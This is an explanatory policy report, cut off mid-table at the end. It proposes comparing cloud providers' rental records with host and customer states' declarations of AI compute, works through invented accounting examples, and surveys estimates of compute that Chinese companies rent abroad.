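# Cloud providers' records of foreign customers as a check on what states declare about their AI compute

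## What is the check, and what would it compare?

A compute declaration is a state's formal statement of the AI computing capacity that it hosts, owns or uses. Researchers who design international agreements on AI tend to start from something like this, because AI models run on specialized chips, which inspectors can count. But a company can also rent thousands of chips in another country and use them over the internet. If its home state declares only the chips on its own soil, it leaves that capacity out.

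Cloud providers rent out computing capacity and bill customers for it, so their records show which customer had how many chips, where and for how long. The check would compare those records with declarations from two states. The host state is where the data center is located. The customer state is where the company using the capacity, or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its ownership chain), has its headquarters.

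This check is a proposal, and nobody runs it at present. No treaty obliges a state to declare its AI compute, so there are no declarations to compare with cloud providers' rental records. Providers already keep those records as ordinary commercial paperwork, and the US government has begun to ask for some of the information in them through export controls.

### Chips, data centers and ways to get capacity

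An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models, which are mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. NVIDIA lists its H100, a well-known example, with 80 gigabytes of memory and a power draw of up to 700 watts. Servers typically hold four or eight H100s. A data center is a building full of such servers, with the power supply, cooling and cabling they need. Ten thousand H100s can draw 7 megawatts, not counting cooling.

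A company that needs accelerators can buy them and install them in its own data center. It can also house servers it owns in another firm's building, which is called colocation. The landlord supplies space, power, cooling and a network connection, and may know little about what is in the racks.

AI compute can also be rented. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a cloud provider supplies the machines and the customer runs software of its choice on them, for an hour or for years. Providers include hyperscalers, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and neoclouds, which are smaller firms that specialize in AI chips. An operator can split one NVIDIA H100 into as many as seven separate instances, so a customer's bill may show a seventh of a chip. When a customer uses chips in another country over a network, without ever taking possession of them, export-control lawyers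 call this remote access.

Finally, a company can use a finished model over the internet without buying or renting chips. It sends a question, pays for the answer, and cannot control what else the machines do.

### Whose compute is it?

Suppose a company from state B rents 10,000 H100s for six months from a provider headquartered in state C, and the chips are located in state A. The chips count as A's by territory, since they draw power from A's grid and A's police could enter the building. They count as C's by ownership, because the provider bought them, and also by operation, because the provider's engineers run the machines and can switch them off. The owner and operator would be in different states, though, if the provider leased its servers from a finance company in a fourth state. The chips count as B's by use, because the company from B decides what runs on them for those six months.

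The answers shift with the way in which the company from B gets its capacity in A:

| Arrangement | Territory | Owner of the chips | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company from B builds its own data center | A | B | B | B |
| Company from B puts its own servers in a C firm's building (colocation) | A | B | B (the C firm runs only the building) | B |
| Company from B rents chips from a C provider (IaaS) | A | C | C | B |
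| Company from B calls a model that a C developer runs on its own chips | A | C | C | C, which sells the answers to B |

Which column matters depends on what the declaration is for. An agreement that sends inspectors into buildings has to count chips by territory, while one that caps how much AI training a state's companies may do has to count them by user. For a cap, the other columns can be badly misleading. If B has 40,000 chips at home and declares all of them, its declaration is accurate but omits a fifth of the chips its companies use. A's declaration overstates what its own companies use by 10,000 chips.

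The problem gets worse if each state picks the column that suits it. A can say that the chips belong to a foreign firm, C can say that they are abroad, and B can say that it owns no such chips. The 10,000 accelerators then appear in no declaration, even though no government has told an outright lie. If the states make the opposite choices, the same chips appear three times.

The user's nationality needs a separate rule, because companies have subsidiaries in other countries. In 2023, US export law adopted a test based on where the user's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, this was the first time that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had based a control on headquarters. CSET wrote that the US government would probably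 refuse a license to send an H100 to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, but would probably grant one for a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud.

That control covered the purchase of chips, and CSET noted at the time that Chinese companies could still rent them. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a commenter warns that Chinese work can move to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States, and the agency replies that it shares the concern. BIS (2026) later announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centers in third countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the test is whether a data center anywhere in the world serves a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a Country Group D:5 destination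 (the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China).

### A unit for counting

A bare count of chips treats an H100 and a much weaker accelerator as equals, so declarations and rental records need a common unit. The obvious candidate is total processing performance (TPP), which US export controls already use. BIS defines it for a chip as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

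added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. One such step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the industry counts it as two operations, hence the 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers that go into the multiplication. It is in the formula because chips get through short numbers faster than long ones: a chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and a chip that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both have a TPP of 4,800, which is the level at which the US controls on data-center chips apply without any further test. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

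The H100's TPP is easy to overstate by a factor of two. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying by 16 gives 31,664. But NVIDIA's figure assumes structured sparsity, in which half of the entries in a table are zeros that the chip can skip, and BIS excludes this. Glenn K. Lockwood's *peak FLOPS*, a technical note on processor speeds, calculates the speed without sparsity from the hardware. The chip has 528 units for this kind of arithmetic, each of which does 1,024 operations per clock tick at 1.83 billion ticks per second, for a total of about 989.4 trillion operations per second. Multiplying that by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 8-bit figures, halved in the same way, give the same result, while the 64-bit ones give only about 4,300 and so do not count.

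A rougher calculation gives a similar result. The US rule of November 2026 sets its threshold at 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that this equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 TPP each. The 10,000 chips in the invented case total about 158 million TPP.

A host state that worked from the brochure and a provider that worked from the legal definition could describe the same building in good faith and differ by a factor of two. Any agreement would have to settle on a definition first. TPP has the advantage of already being defined in detail, and both sides can calculate it from the model and number of the chips without measuring anything.

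TPP also has weaknesses. It is a theoretical peak that ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect how well a large group of chips can train a model. More important for rentals, it is a rate, so it doesn't show how long the chips are used. The company from B might rent 10,000 H100s for six months or 20,000 for three. Either way it would buy about 44 million chip-hours, but a form that asks for capacity on December 31 could show 10,000 chips, 20,000 or none. Rental records have start and end dates because customers pay by time, and a declaration would need those dates too.

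### What a declaration would contain

States have no standard form for declaring their AI compute, but the literature on verification gives a fair idea of what a declaration would contain. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. In their low-tech procedure, each state first reports its AI chips and where they are. Foreign inspectors then visit the data centers, count the chips and install security cameras so that none leave unnoticed. An agreement to limit the size of training runs would also require a registry of what the chips have been doing, complete enough to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

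The census could leave out small sites, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that this is safe. Developers may be able to spread one training run over several data centers with, say, 5,000 chips each. Renters could do the same, and a company that wanted to hide its activity would presumably rent its 10,000 chips from several providers.

A census of this sort counts the chips within each state's borders. If every state with AI chips took part, A's declaration would include the H100s in A and would leave out only the customer's name. But if the agreement covers only two or three powers, and B signs while A does not, nobody counts the chips in A, and companies from B can go on using them. Scher and Thiergart observe that verification is easier when AI chips are in few countries, because fewer governments have to join. Renting reduces that advantage, since a state with few chips of its own can still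 have companies that use a great many.

Rental records can test a declaration only if it includes two entries beyond the census. The host state would have to break down the capacity on its soil by customer state, and the customer state would have to list the compute its companies use abroad, by location and provider.

None of this has been put into practice. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, considers possible agreements between states and concludes that rules on what data centers compute cannot be verified today, but could be after about five years of serious effort. A declaration of capacity would be less demanding. The closest thing to a hosting return is a national plan in Malaysia, where the trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Neither figure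 would show who rents the chips, and the plan does not require Malaysia to share any information with other governments.

### Mirror reporting, without the customs post

The check is modeled on mirror reporting, which is familiar from the arms trade. The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms, in operation since the early 1990s, invites governments to report each year the tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons they have exported and imported, so the same transfer can appear in both the seller's report and the buyer's. If one state reports selling 40 tanks to a neighbor and the neighbor reports buying 25, the other 15 need explaining. Often the cause is ordinary, such as one state counting at shipment and the other at arrival, or the two defining a tank differently. But a buyer who wants to hide a purchase needs the seller to leave it out of its report too.

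Customs authorities don't record compute rentals. The chips cross a border once, when the provider brings them into A, and after that the tenants can change every week while only data moves. For years US export law did not treat renting out compute as a shipment either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, quotes earlier BIS advice that a seller of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." Statistics on trade in services may include the payment, but not the number of chips. Only the provider routinely records the quantity, place and dates, so its rental record has to take the place of the exporter's return.

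This changes who has to cooperate. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a survey of ten ways to catch secret training runs and unauthorized data centers, separates methods that need the suspected state's consent from those that need little or none. Rental records can belong to either group. When a company from B rents from a provider in C, B does not control the evidence about it, just as an arms importer cannot edit the exporter's records. When the company rents from a provider that is also from B but owns a data center in A, the provider and customer answer to the same government, and only A's declaration could contradict B's.

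## How would the three sets of figures be compared, and which false declarations would show?

The comparison is bookkeeping. At any moment an accelerator either serves a user from some state or stands idle. Write K(i) for the capacity installed in host state i, u(i, j) for the part of it that companies from state j use, and idle(i) for the part that has no user. Then

K(i) = Σⱼ u(i, j) + idle(i),

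where the sum runs over all customer states j, including i itself. The same entries, added up from the customer's side, give the capacity that j's companies use around the world:

U(j) = Σᵢ u(i, j),

where the sum runs over all host states i, including j itself.

The host state can supply K(i), because it can count the chips on its soil. The customer state can supply U(j), ideally with a breakdown by host state. The providers supply the entries u(i, j). Each provider knows only its own customers, so somebody has to add up the returns of all the providers in i. If a company runs its own chips in its own building, those chips appear in the host's inventory but in no rental record, so the host would have to list them separately.

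For three states, the six totals alone (three inventories and three declarations of use) don't determine the nine entries in the middle, because a great many sets of entries add up to the same totals.

### A worked example

In this invented example, host state A declares an inventory of 100,000 H100-equivalents (capacity in TPP divided by the H100's roughly 15,800). State B declares that its companies use 12,000 abroad, all of them in A. For simplicity, every chip in A belongs to a cloud provider.

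| Who uses the capacity in A | Providers' records | Declaration by the users' own state |
|---|---|---|
| Companies from A | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Companies with parents in B | 30,000 | 12,000 |
| Companies from C | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Nobody (idle) | 5,000 | – |
| Total | 100,000 | 77,000 |

Without the providers' column, an outsider would see 100,000 chips and declared users for 77,000, and A could say the other 23,000 were idle. The providers' records show that only 5,000 of those are idle and that companies from B are renting the other 18,000, which B has not declared.

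B may still have an innocent explanation. Suppose that the providers report averages for the last quarter of the year and B reports averages for the whole year. B might then account for much of the gap like this:

| Cause | Why the figures differ | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved or used | Providers count the chips that customers have reserved, B only those that were running | 3,000 |
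| Peak or average | B's companies had 4,000 extra chips in the last quarter only, which B averages out to 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Different dates | A rental of 2,000 chips began in October, but B counts from the first invoice, which came in January | 2,000 |
| Subsidiary or parent | A subsidiary registered in a fourth state signed the contract, and B lists only companies registered in B | 3,000 |
| Chip conversion | B counts 1,000 newer chips as one each, the providers as two each | 1,000 |
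| Total | | 12,000 |

An agreement could prevent most of these differences by fixing the definitions in advance. It would need to, because a government that can choose its definitions afterwards can explain away almost any discrepancy. Measuring use in chip-hours over an agreed period would prevent differences caused by peaks and dates. Counting chips as in use from the moment a customer is free to use them would prevent those caused by reservations. Otherwise, chips that a customer has reserved but left switched off would be neither in use nor available to anyone else, and the first identity would not balance.

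It is tempting to go further and compare the amount of computation instead of the number of chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose audits of cloud providers that would work out each customer's computation as

peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators,

where utilization is the share of the peak that the chips actually reach. This says more about what a customer could have trained, but two honest parties can easily get different answers. The provider may have to assume a utilization it has not measured. The customer may count only the useful operations, although, as Scher and Thiergart point out, chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In their example, an operator declares a training run of 10^25 operations and the chips have done 1.5 × 10^25. Chips and hours are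 safer to compare.

Ownership is harder to settle, because the accounts need exactly one customer state for each chip and legal tests of ownership don't guarantee that. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) cites a US financial regulation that defines a company's beneficial owners as the people who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25%. Under that test, one company could have four owners from four countries. The US rule of November 2026 goes by the location of a company's headquarters or its ultimate parent, which can be in different states. That makes sense for a prohibition, where either link to a listed country is enough, but it would enter the same chips in the accounts twice. Using only the ultimate parent is better here, although joint ventures would need a separate rule.

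Resale is the one familiar source of confusion missing from B's list. Suppose that a provider rents 10,000 chips to a reseller, the reseller rents them to companies from B, and both firms report them. The providers' total for A would be 110,000, well over A's inventory. In the example the totals agree, so double counting can't explain B's gap unless another provider has left out the same number of chips. A reseller can also put chips under the wrong state. If a reseller had its headquarters in B and served companies from C, the providers' figure for B would be too high, but C's declaration would then exceed the 5,000 in the records.

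### What a 10% error leaves

If B can document every line of its list, the comparable figures are 18,000 and 12,000, which leaves 6,000 H100-equivalents unexplained. If B can document none, the gap is still 18,000. Either way, the figures will contain ordinary mistakes. Suppose each can be off by 10%.

If there is no innocent explanation, the true figure could be as low as 27,000 for the providers' 30,000 and as high as 13,200 for B's 12,000, so at least 13,800 are missing. With B's full list, the same calculation gives 16,200 minus 13,200, or 3,000, which is still about four times the threshold of 750 H100s in the US rule of November 2026.

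By the formula above, the larger remainder of 13,800 H100s would perform about 4 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40% utilization. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, the most powerful models of 2024 took roughly 10^25 operations to train, so the missing chips could train about four such models in a quarter.

This calculation works only because the providers report B's share directly. Otherwise, an inspector would have to subtract A's own use, C's use and the idle chips from A's inventory. The answer would again be 30,000, but the errors in the four figures would add up. In the worst case, the result would be 90,000 − 66,000 − 5,500 − 5,500 = 13,000, which is less than the 13,200 that B might really be using, so the discrepancy would disappear. In a state with a million chips, a 10% error in the count would be as large as A's entire inventory. Inspectors can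 therefore use an inventory to detect that a large site is missing, but it is a poor way to find one foreign customer.

### Who misreports, and where it shows

So far only B has been suspected of filing a false figure, but any of the three parties can do so, alone or in agreement with another. In the table below, any party not listed in the first column reports honestly.

| Who misreports | What they do | What reveals it |
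|---|---|---|
| Host | Leaves a rented site out of its inventory | The providers' total for A exceeds A's inventory |
| Customer state | Leaves out chips that its companies rent abroad | The providers' figure for B exceeds B's declaration |
| Provider | Drops a customer from its return | A's inventory exceeds the providers' total, and B's declaration exceeds the providers' figure for B |
| Provider | Books B's chips as idle or under another state | The total still adds up, but B's declaration exceeds the providers' figure for B |
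| Host and customer state | A leaves out the site, B leaves out the chips | The providers' records exceed both declarations |
| Provider and customer state | Both leave out the rental | A's inventory exceeds the providers' total, unless the provider books the chips as idle |
| Host and provider | Both leave out the site | B's declaration, if it names the host and the provider |
| All three | All leave out the site | Nothing in the accounts |

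A mismatch shows that a figure is wrong, but not which one. In the example, B could be hiding its use of 18,000 chips, or a provider could be inventing that use, perhaps to make its business look better or to get B into trouble. A's inventory makes such an invention harder to sustain, because the provider would need 18,000 real chips that nobody else is using. A's companies and C's companies account for the chips they use, so the provider could only be counting idle ones.

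Idle capacity is the weakest entry in the accounts because only the provider can vouch for it. A provider can hide a tenant by reporting the tenant's chips as idle, or invent one by reporting idle chips as rented. Measuring electricity use would partly solve this. Busy H100s draw up to 700 watts each, so 18,000 of them draw up to 12.6 megawatts. Idle ones draw far less, so a meter reading should show whether 5,000 chips are idle or 23,000. Avellar and Grunewald's audits would use data on utilization or power draw where providers have them.

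The inventory can be wrong too, even when the host government is honest. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in during an inspection for equipment that had already left. An inspector who counted the stickers would conclude that every chip was present. But the accounts must also show who uses each server, so the operator would have to list the replicas as idle or invent a tenant.

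A host state's breakdown of its inventory by customer state is probably not independent evidence. The host state knows for itself how many chips there are, but it has no obvious way to find out who is using the chips in a private data center except by asking the provider. If it copies its breakdown from the providers' returns, the two will agree whether or not they are true. An independent breakdown would give three figures for each entry, and two of them might agree against a false one.

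Some providers will not report. Partial records can still show that B left chips out, but they can't confirm that its declaration is complete. If the providers that report supply 20,000 of the 30,000 H100-equivalents that B's companies rent, their records show that B's declaration of 12,000 is at least 8,000 too low. If they supply fewer than 12,000, the records don't reveal the understatement. A company from B that wanted to avoid detection would prefer providers that don't report.

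### A site that neither host nor provider lists

Suppose that A also has 20,000 H100s in a converted warehouse, whose operator rents them to companies from B. A leaves the warehouse out of its inventory, the operator files no return, and B doesn't declare its companies' use of the chips. Both sides of the first identity are then 20,000 too low, so it still balances, and so does the second. More careful bookkeeping won't reveal the chips, because none of the three sets of figures includes them.

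According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, verifiers who want to establish that there is no undeclared use of AI compute have to account for the use of the data centers they know about and make sure that there are no others. Rental records help with the first task, but the second needs evidence from other sources.

The accounts extend most naturally to chip sales, because all the chips ever made, minus those scrapped, should equal the sum of K(i) over all states plus any chips in transit or in storage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would have governments obtain several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors and compare them with the clusters that owners have declared. It argues that even secret government projects have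 probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

The worldwide total is too imprecise to reveal the warehouse. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, which leaves on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore contain roughly a million chips at most, and the warehouse would hold 2% of that number.

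Figures for a single country are more promising. If sellers had shipped 125,000 H100-equivalents to A and A declared 100,000, A would have to account for the other 25,000. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* treats a surge of imports far beyond the needs of a region's declared facilities as a sign of non-compliance. It also notes that a state could get around this by making chips at home or using older ones. A state could also smuggle chips in. Chips pass from a few large distributors to a much more scattered network of resellers, and Avellar and Grunewald expect paperwork checks to work mainly against buyers of low to moderate sophistication.

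The warehouse itself might also be detected. Its chips would draw up to 14 megawatts and give off that much heat, which satellites or data from the power grid might pick up. To hide these signs, an operator can put the site underground, pump the heat into a large body of water or build next to a power plant. Scher and Thiergart think that looking for buildings may work for sites with more than about 50,000 AI chips, but they trust it less than tracking the chips. The warehouse is much smaller than the site of 100,000 H100-equivalents that *How to Catch a GPU* considers difficult to conceal, and even at that larger size the paper would not rule out a hidden site with full confidence.

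A state could also hide chips inside a data center it has declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers secret rooms, and chips that staff move from room to room ahead of the inspectors. It proposes checking the building's design and watching the exits during a visit.

A warehouse that sells to the public is easier to find than a secret military site because it has customers, invoices and staff. But if all three parties keep quiet, comparing their declarations will not reveal it, and any discovery will come from a whistleblower, an intelligence service or a bank.

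### When is a provider independent of the state it checks?

Collusion sometimes requires no agreement between the two parties, because one government can give orders to both. The table of misreporting presents it as a choice that the parties might make.

If a Chinese company rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia from an American provider, Malaysia can count the chips, the provider has the rental record, and China declares what its companies use abroad. If China leaves the rental out, it can't order the provider to do the same. It may have some leverage if the provider also does business in China, but the US government can demand the records. At least two governments, or China and a foreign company, would have to work together to hide the rental.

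If the same company rented the same number of chips in Malaysia from a Chinese provider, Beijing could omit the rental from its own declaration and have the provider omit it from its return. Malaysia's inventory would then be the only one of the three sets of figures left to check against. It would show 10,000 chips without a user if the provider left out the customer, but nothing unusual if the provider reported the chips as idle. American sales records might show that 10,000 H100s had gone to that provider, but not who was using them. If the chips were also Chinese, for instance from Huawei, there would be no American sales records to consult.

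So a rental record is separate evidence about a state only if that state can't dictate its contents. Chinese officials would presumably apply the same test to an American company that rents from an American provider in Malaysia, and they would be right to. The provider's nationality matters more than the data center's location, which is Malaysia in all three cases.

A provider that is independent of its customer's government can still be biased. The American provider earns money from its Chinese customer, and if US law forbids the rental, the provider has a strong motive to record the customer under another name. The US is also China's rival, so China may suspect that the records exaggerate the customer's use, and the two sides would need some way to authenticate them. But if the provider understates that use, Malaysia's inventory may show compute that the provider's records don't account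 for, and if the provider overstates it, China can object.

Intermediaries can make the check less independent even if nobody forges a record. An American provider may rent its chips to a firm in Singapore, which rents them to the Chinese company. The American record is then accurate and independent, but it lists only the Singaporean firm as the customer. The comparison needs the record of the firm that rents directly to the Chinese company, and that record is independent only if Beijing can't influence the firm.

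### How this relates to existing verification proposals

Nuclear inspectors have long compared figures from different sources. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, evaluates each state roughly once a year. It uses three streams of information: what the state reports; what the agency collects itself, mostly through inspections; and everything else, including open sources and information that states volunteer about one another. The agency compares the streams, so to go undetected, a false report has to agree with evidence that the state did not supply.

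Nuclear safeguards also rely partly on bookkeeping. A nuclear facility files a list of its material, giving the type, quantity, form and location of each item and any changes since the last report. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses these lists to calculate a material balance, which tests whether all the declared material is accounted for, and compares them with what its inspectors find on site.

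Krawec proposes a counterpart for AI, in which operators would confidentially list the chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems in a data center. She rates its feasibility as low for now, because it needs an international body with the power to demand the lists. The lists would supply K(i) but would not include information about customers. Rental records would fit best into the agency's third stream, if the state with authority over a provider passed them on as information about another state.

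Records matter more for compute than for plutonium because nobody can recount last year's chip-hours. An inspector who doubts last year's plutonium list can weigh the material still in storage. The chips also remain, but once a rental ends, the only evidence of who had them is in records such as logs, contracts and invoices.

Most of the other proposals also rely on several kinds of evidence at once. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* combines ten methods so that one can cover the gaps in another, for instance by pairing energy monitoring with customs data, and whistleblowers' claims with financial records. The ten do not include providers' customer records. The closest is financial intelligence, under which banks would flag large purchases of AI hardware.

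Harack and colleagues expect satellite images and intelligence operations to limit how far a state can get with incomplete or false declarations. They also emphasize mechanisms on the chips, devices elsewhere in the data center, and evidence from staff. Baker and colleagues combine six largely independent layers: chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They want each layer, once fully built, to be able to verify compliance on its own. Rental records could not meet that standard because they show who had the chips but not what ran on them.

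Scher and Thiergart describe a registry of chip activity that uses similar arithmetic. For the chips in a data center, it subtracts the uses the operator has declared from what the chips could have done. The comparison with rental records applies the same subtraction to customers and states, but takes the two figures from different parties.

Avellar and Grunewald's proposed audits come closest, because they use the same records. Twice a year, a provider would add up each customer's computation from allocation logs, billing records and usage data, check the sum against the accelerator-hours it had billed, and report to BIS or an accredited auditor. Providers would also share information, as banks do to detect fraud, because a customer could stay under a limit by using several of them. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium, which on their scale means that a sophisticated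 actor could still evade it. They also acknowledge that companies could falsify the documents that most of their mechanisms rely on.

They suggest that such methods could later help to monitor international agreements, but the audits themselves serve one government, which wants to know whether a customer has exceeded a limit. Both figures in the cross-check also come from the provider. The three-way comparison would set the provider's figures against the host's count of the hardware and a declaration by the customer's state. It would therefore depend on foreign governments being willing to file their own figures, which an export-control agency does not need.

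## How much AI compute is rented across borders, and by whom?

Published estimates of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad center on about a million H100-equivalents, ten times state A's inventory in the invented example. China gets most of the attention because US export controls stop its companies from buying the most advanced chips but, until November 2026, appeared to let them rent the same chips in other countries.

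### Estimates for China

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published one estimate in April 2026, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and another in November, in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Between those dates, King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) gave a lower and an upper bound. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* summarizes a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

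| Estimate | Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) | 36% |
| King, May | 670,000 to 9 million | – |
| Institute for Progress | 1 million in 2026, 2.8 million by the end of 2027 | 22%, then 32% |
| ChinaTalk, November | About 1.2 million suitable for training the most advanced models | A fifth of all compute, a third of the part suitable for such training |

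ChinaTalk's April figure starts from reported deals. Its author gave each known cluster a range of possible sizes and added ranges for other data centers in America, Europe and Asia, based on tender documents and press reports. He then applied a multiplier for rentals that nobody has discovered, and had a computer draw values from all these ranges many times over. The largest uncertainty was a single site, the ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. (ByteDance is the Chinese company that owns TikTok.)

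King's lower bound also comes from reported deals, but she derives her upper bound from chip sales. Chip makers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies with no cloud business leaves 16 million, and also excluding what the leading US laboratories use leaves 11 million. After further sorting of NVIDIA's smaller customers, about 9 million remain for anyone to rent. China could reach that figure only by renting all of them, so it is useful only as a ceiling. King thinks the true number is near 670,000, if the press reports are accurate.

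Three of the four estimates are therefore close to a million, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk and King both rely on what journalists happened to find out and would both miss a large deal that no journalist heard about. A single news item can also change such estimates a lot. When US prosecutors described the Super Micro smuggling scheme, ChinaTalk's median estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000.

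A companion article from ChinaTalk tried to check the April total by estimating how much compute China's AI models would need. Its estimate was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost the same as the count of chips, although its author described much of the method as guesswork. Even a correct total would not show how much of the compute was rented, because the total would be the same if 300,000 of the chips that ChinaTalk counted as rented had really been smuggled.

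The estimated share of China's compute that is rented fell from 36% in April to about a fifth in November, while the estimated rented amount hardly changed. The shares differ because the estimates disagree more about the chips inside China than about the ones its companies rent. The Institute for Progress puts all of China's compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents.

They also differ on what the rented chips are good for. The April article expresses doubt that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs, because of network delays. The November article describes them as especially suitable for these runs, because they are in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips. The later view seems more plausible. Network delay is a problem when one training run is spread over distant sites, but it matters little if all the chips are in one building and the customer only sends instructions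 from Beijing.

### What the host states' figures measure

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appear among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review. But checking what states declare about their AI compute requires figures for installed capacity, not a ranking of importers. The more specific figures are in megawatts or money, and often cover only one company.

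Aolani, a cloud provider founded in Singapore, had committed to about 80 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia in 2026. In October it signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts, Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reports. Aolani expects to have 48,000 accelerators in a little over 100 megawatts, according to a company announcement, LiveNews.co.nz's *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure Across Southeast Asia* (2026). That is roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the cooling, so megawatts can be converted into an approximate number of chips.

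At that rate, 580 megawatts would run about 290,000 accelerators. If they were all B200s, from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation, they would equal about 660,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what Chinese companies are estimated to rent worldwide. But the plan is still only a letter of intent, and Aolani does not expect the new sites to start operating before the second half of 2027.

The US and the United Arab Emirates plan a campus in Abu Dhabi that will eventually draw 5 gigawatts, according to Combs (2025), in *AI chip smuggling 'gets more airtime than it should'*. That would be enough power for about 2.5 million accelerators at 2 kilowatts each. These figures are for the finished campus, so they don't show how many chips are in the Gulf now or which countries' companies use them.

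Bangkok Post's *Jitters over ban on AI chip exports* reports that Thailand's Board of Investment received 27 applications for data center and cloud projects worth 290 billion baht from 2022 to 2024, and eight more worth 183 billion baht in the first five months of 2025. These sums cover the whole industry, including cloud services unrelated to AI.

The best-known figure for Singapore, from NVIDIA's accounts, is the share of revenue that NVIDIA billed to customers with Singapore addresses. According to a JPMorgan report cited by NDTV Profit, that share rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the US introduced export controls, and NVIDIA stopped disclosing it in July 2025. The figure is based only on billing addresses, so it does not show how many of NVIDIA's chips were in Singapore or whether Singaporean companies were using them.

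Singapore was a hard place to put so many chips. In 2019 it temporarily stopped approving new data centers because they needed too much land, water and energy, and Malaysia welcomed the industry instead (The Star, *How Malaysia's data centres became the engine powering China's AI ambitions*, 2025). When Singapore investigated suspected fraud in server shipments in 2025, its minister K. Shanmugam said the servers had gone on to Malaysia, but the government did not know whether they had stayed there, Fortune (2025) reported. Records of the same server can therefore list Singapore on the invoice, Malaysia on the customs form and a Chinese company as the renter.

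### ByteDance and Tencent

The largest documented lease is ByteDance's with Aolani. According to *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* in Tom's Hardware, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, Aolani would own and operate 500 racks in Malaysia with 72 B200s in each, or 36,000 chips in total, worth about $2.5 billion. By TPP, they equal about 82,000 H100s (90,000 with ChinaTalk's slightly higher conversion factor), over a hundred times the threshold in the US rule of November 2026. Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025.

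Aolani and NVIDIA defended the arrangement as lawful. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports that Aolani told the Journal it follows all export controls and that its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim to them. NVIDIA said the rules are meant to allow clouds outside controlled countries.

It is less clear how many of the 36,000 chips have been installed. Aolani announced in September 2026 that 22,000 additional accelerators would bring its total to just over 48,000 in early 2027. That leaves about 26,000 others, fewer than ByteDance's cluster alone was supposed to contain. Either the plan has changed or some of the cluster's chips are among the 22,000 still to come.

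ByteDance also uses more than 2,000 B200s in Norway, leased from the British neocloud Nscale through a Singapore subsidiary, Spring (SG) Pte Ltd. Spring brought in 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nscale's filing for a US stock market listing does not mention ByteDance directly, and that a supporting document describes Spring only as a significant customer. Classifying customers by registered address would therefore attribute these chips to Singapore instead of China, the country of the ultimate parent.

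Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

| Customer | Provider | Site | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
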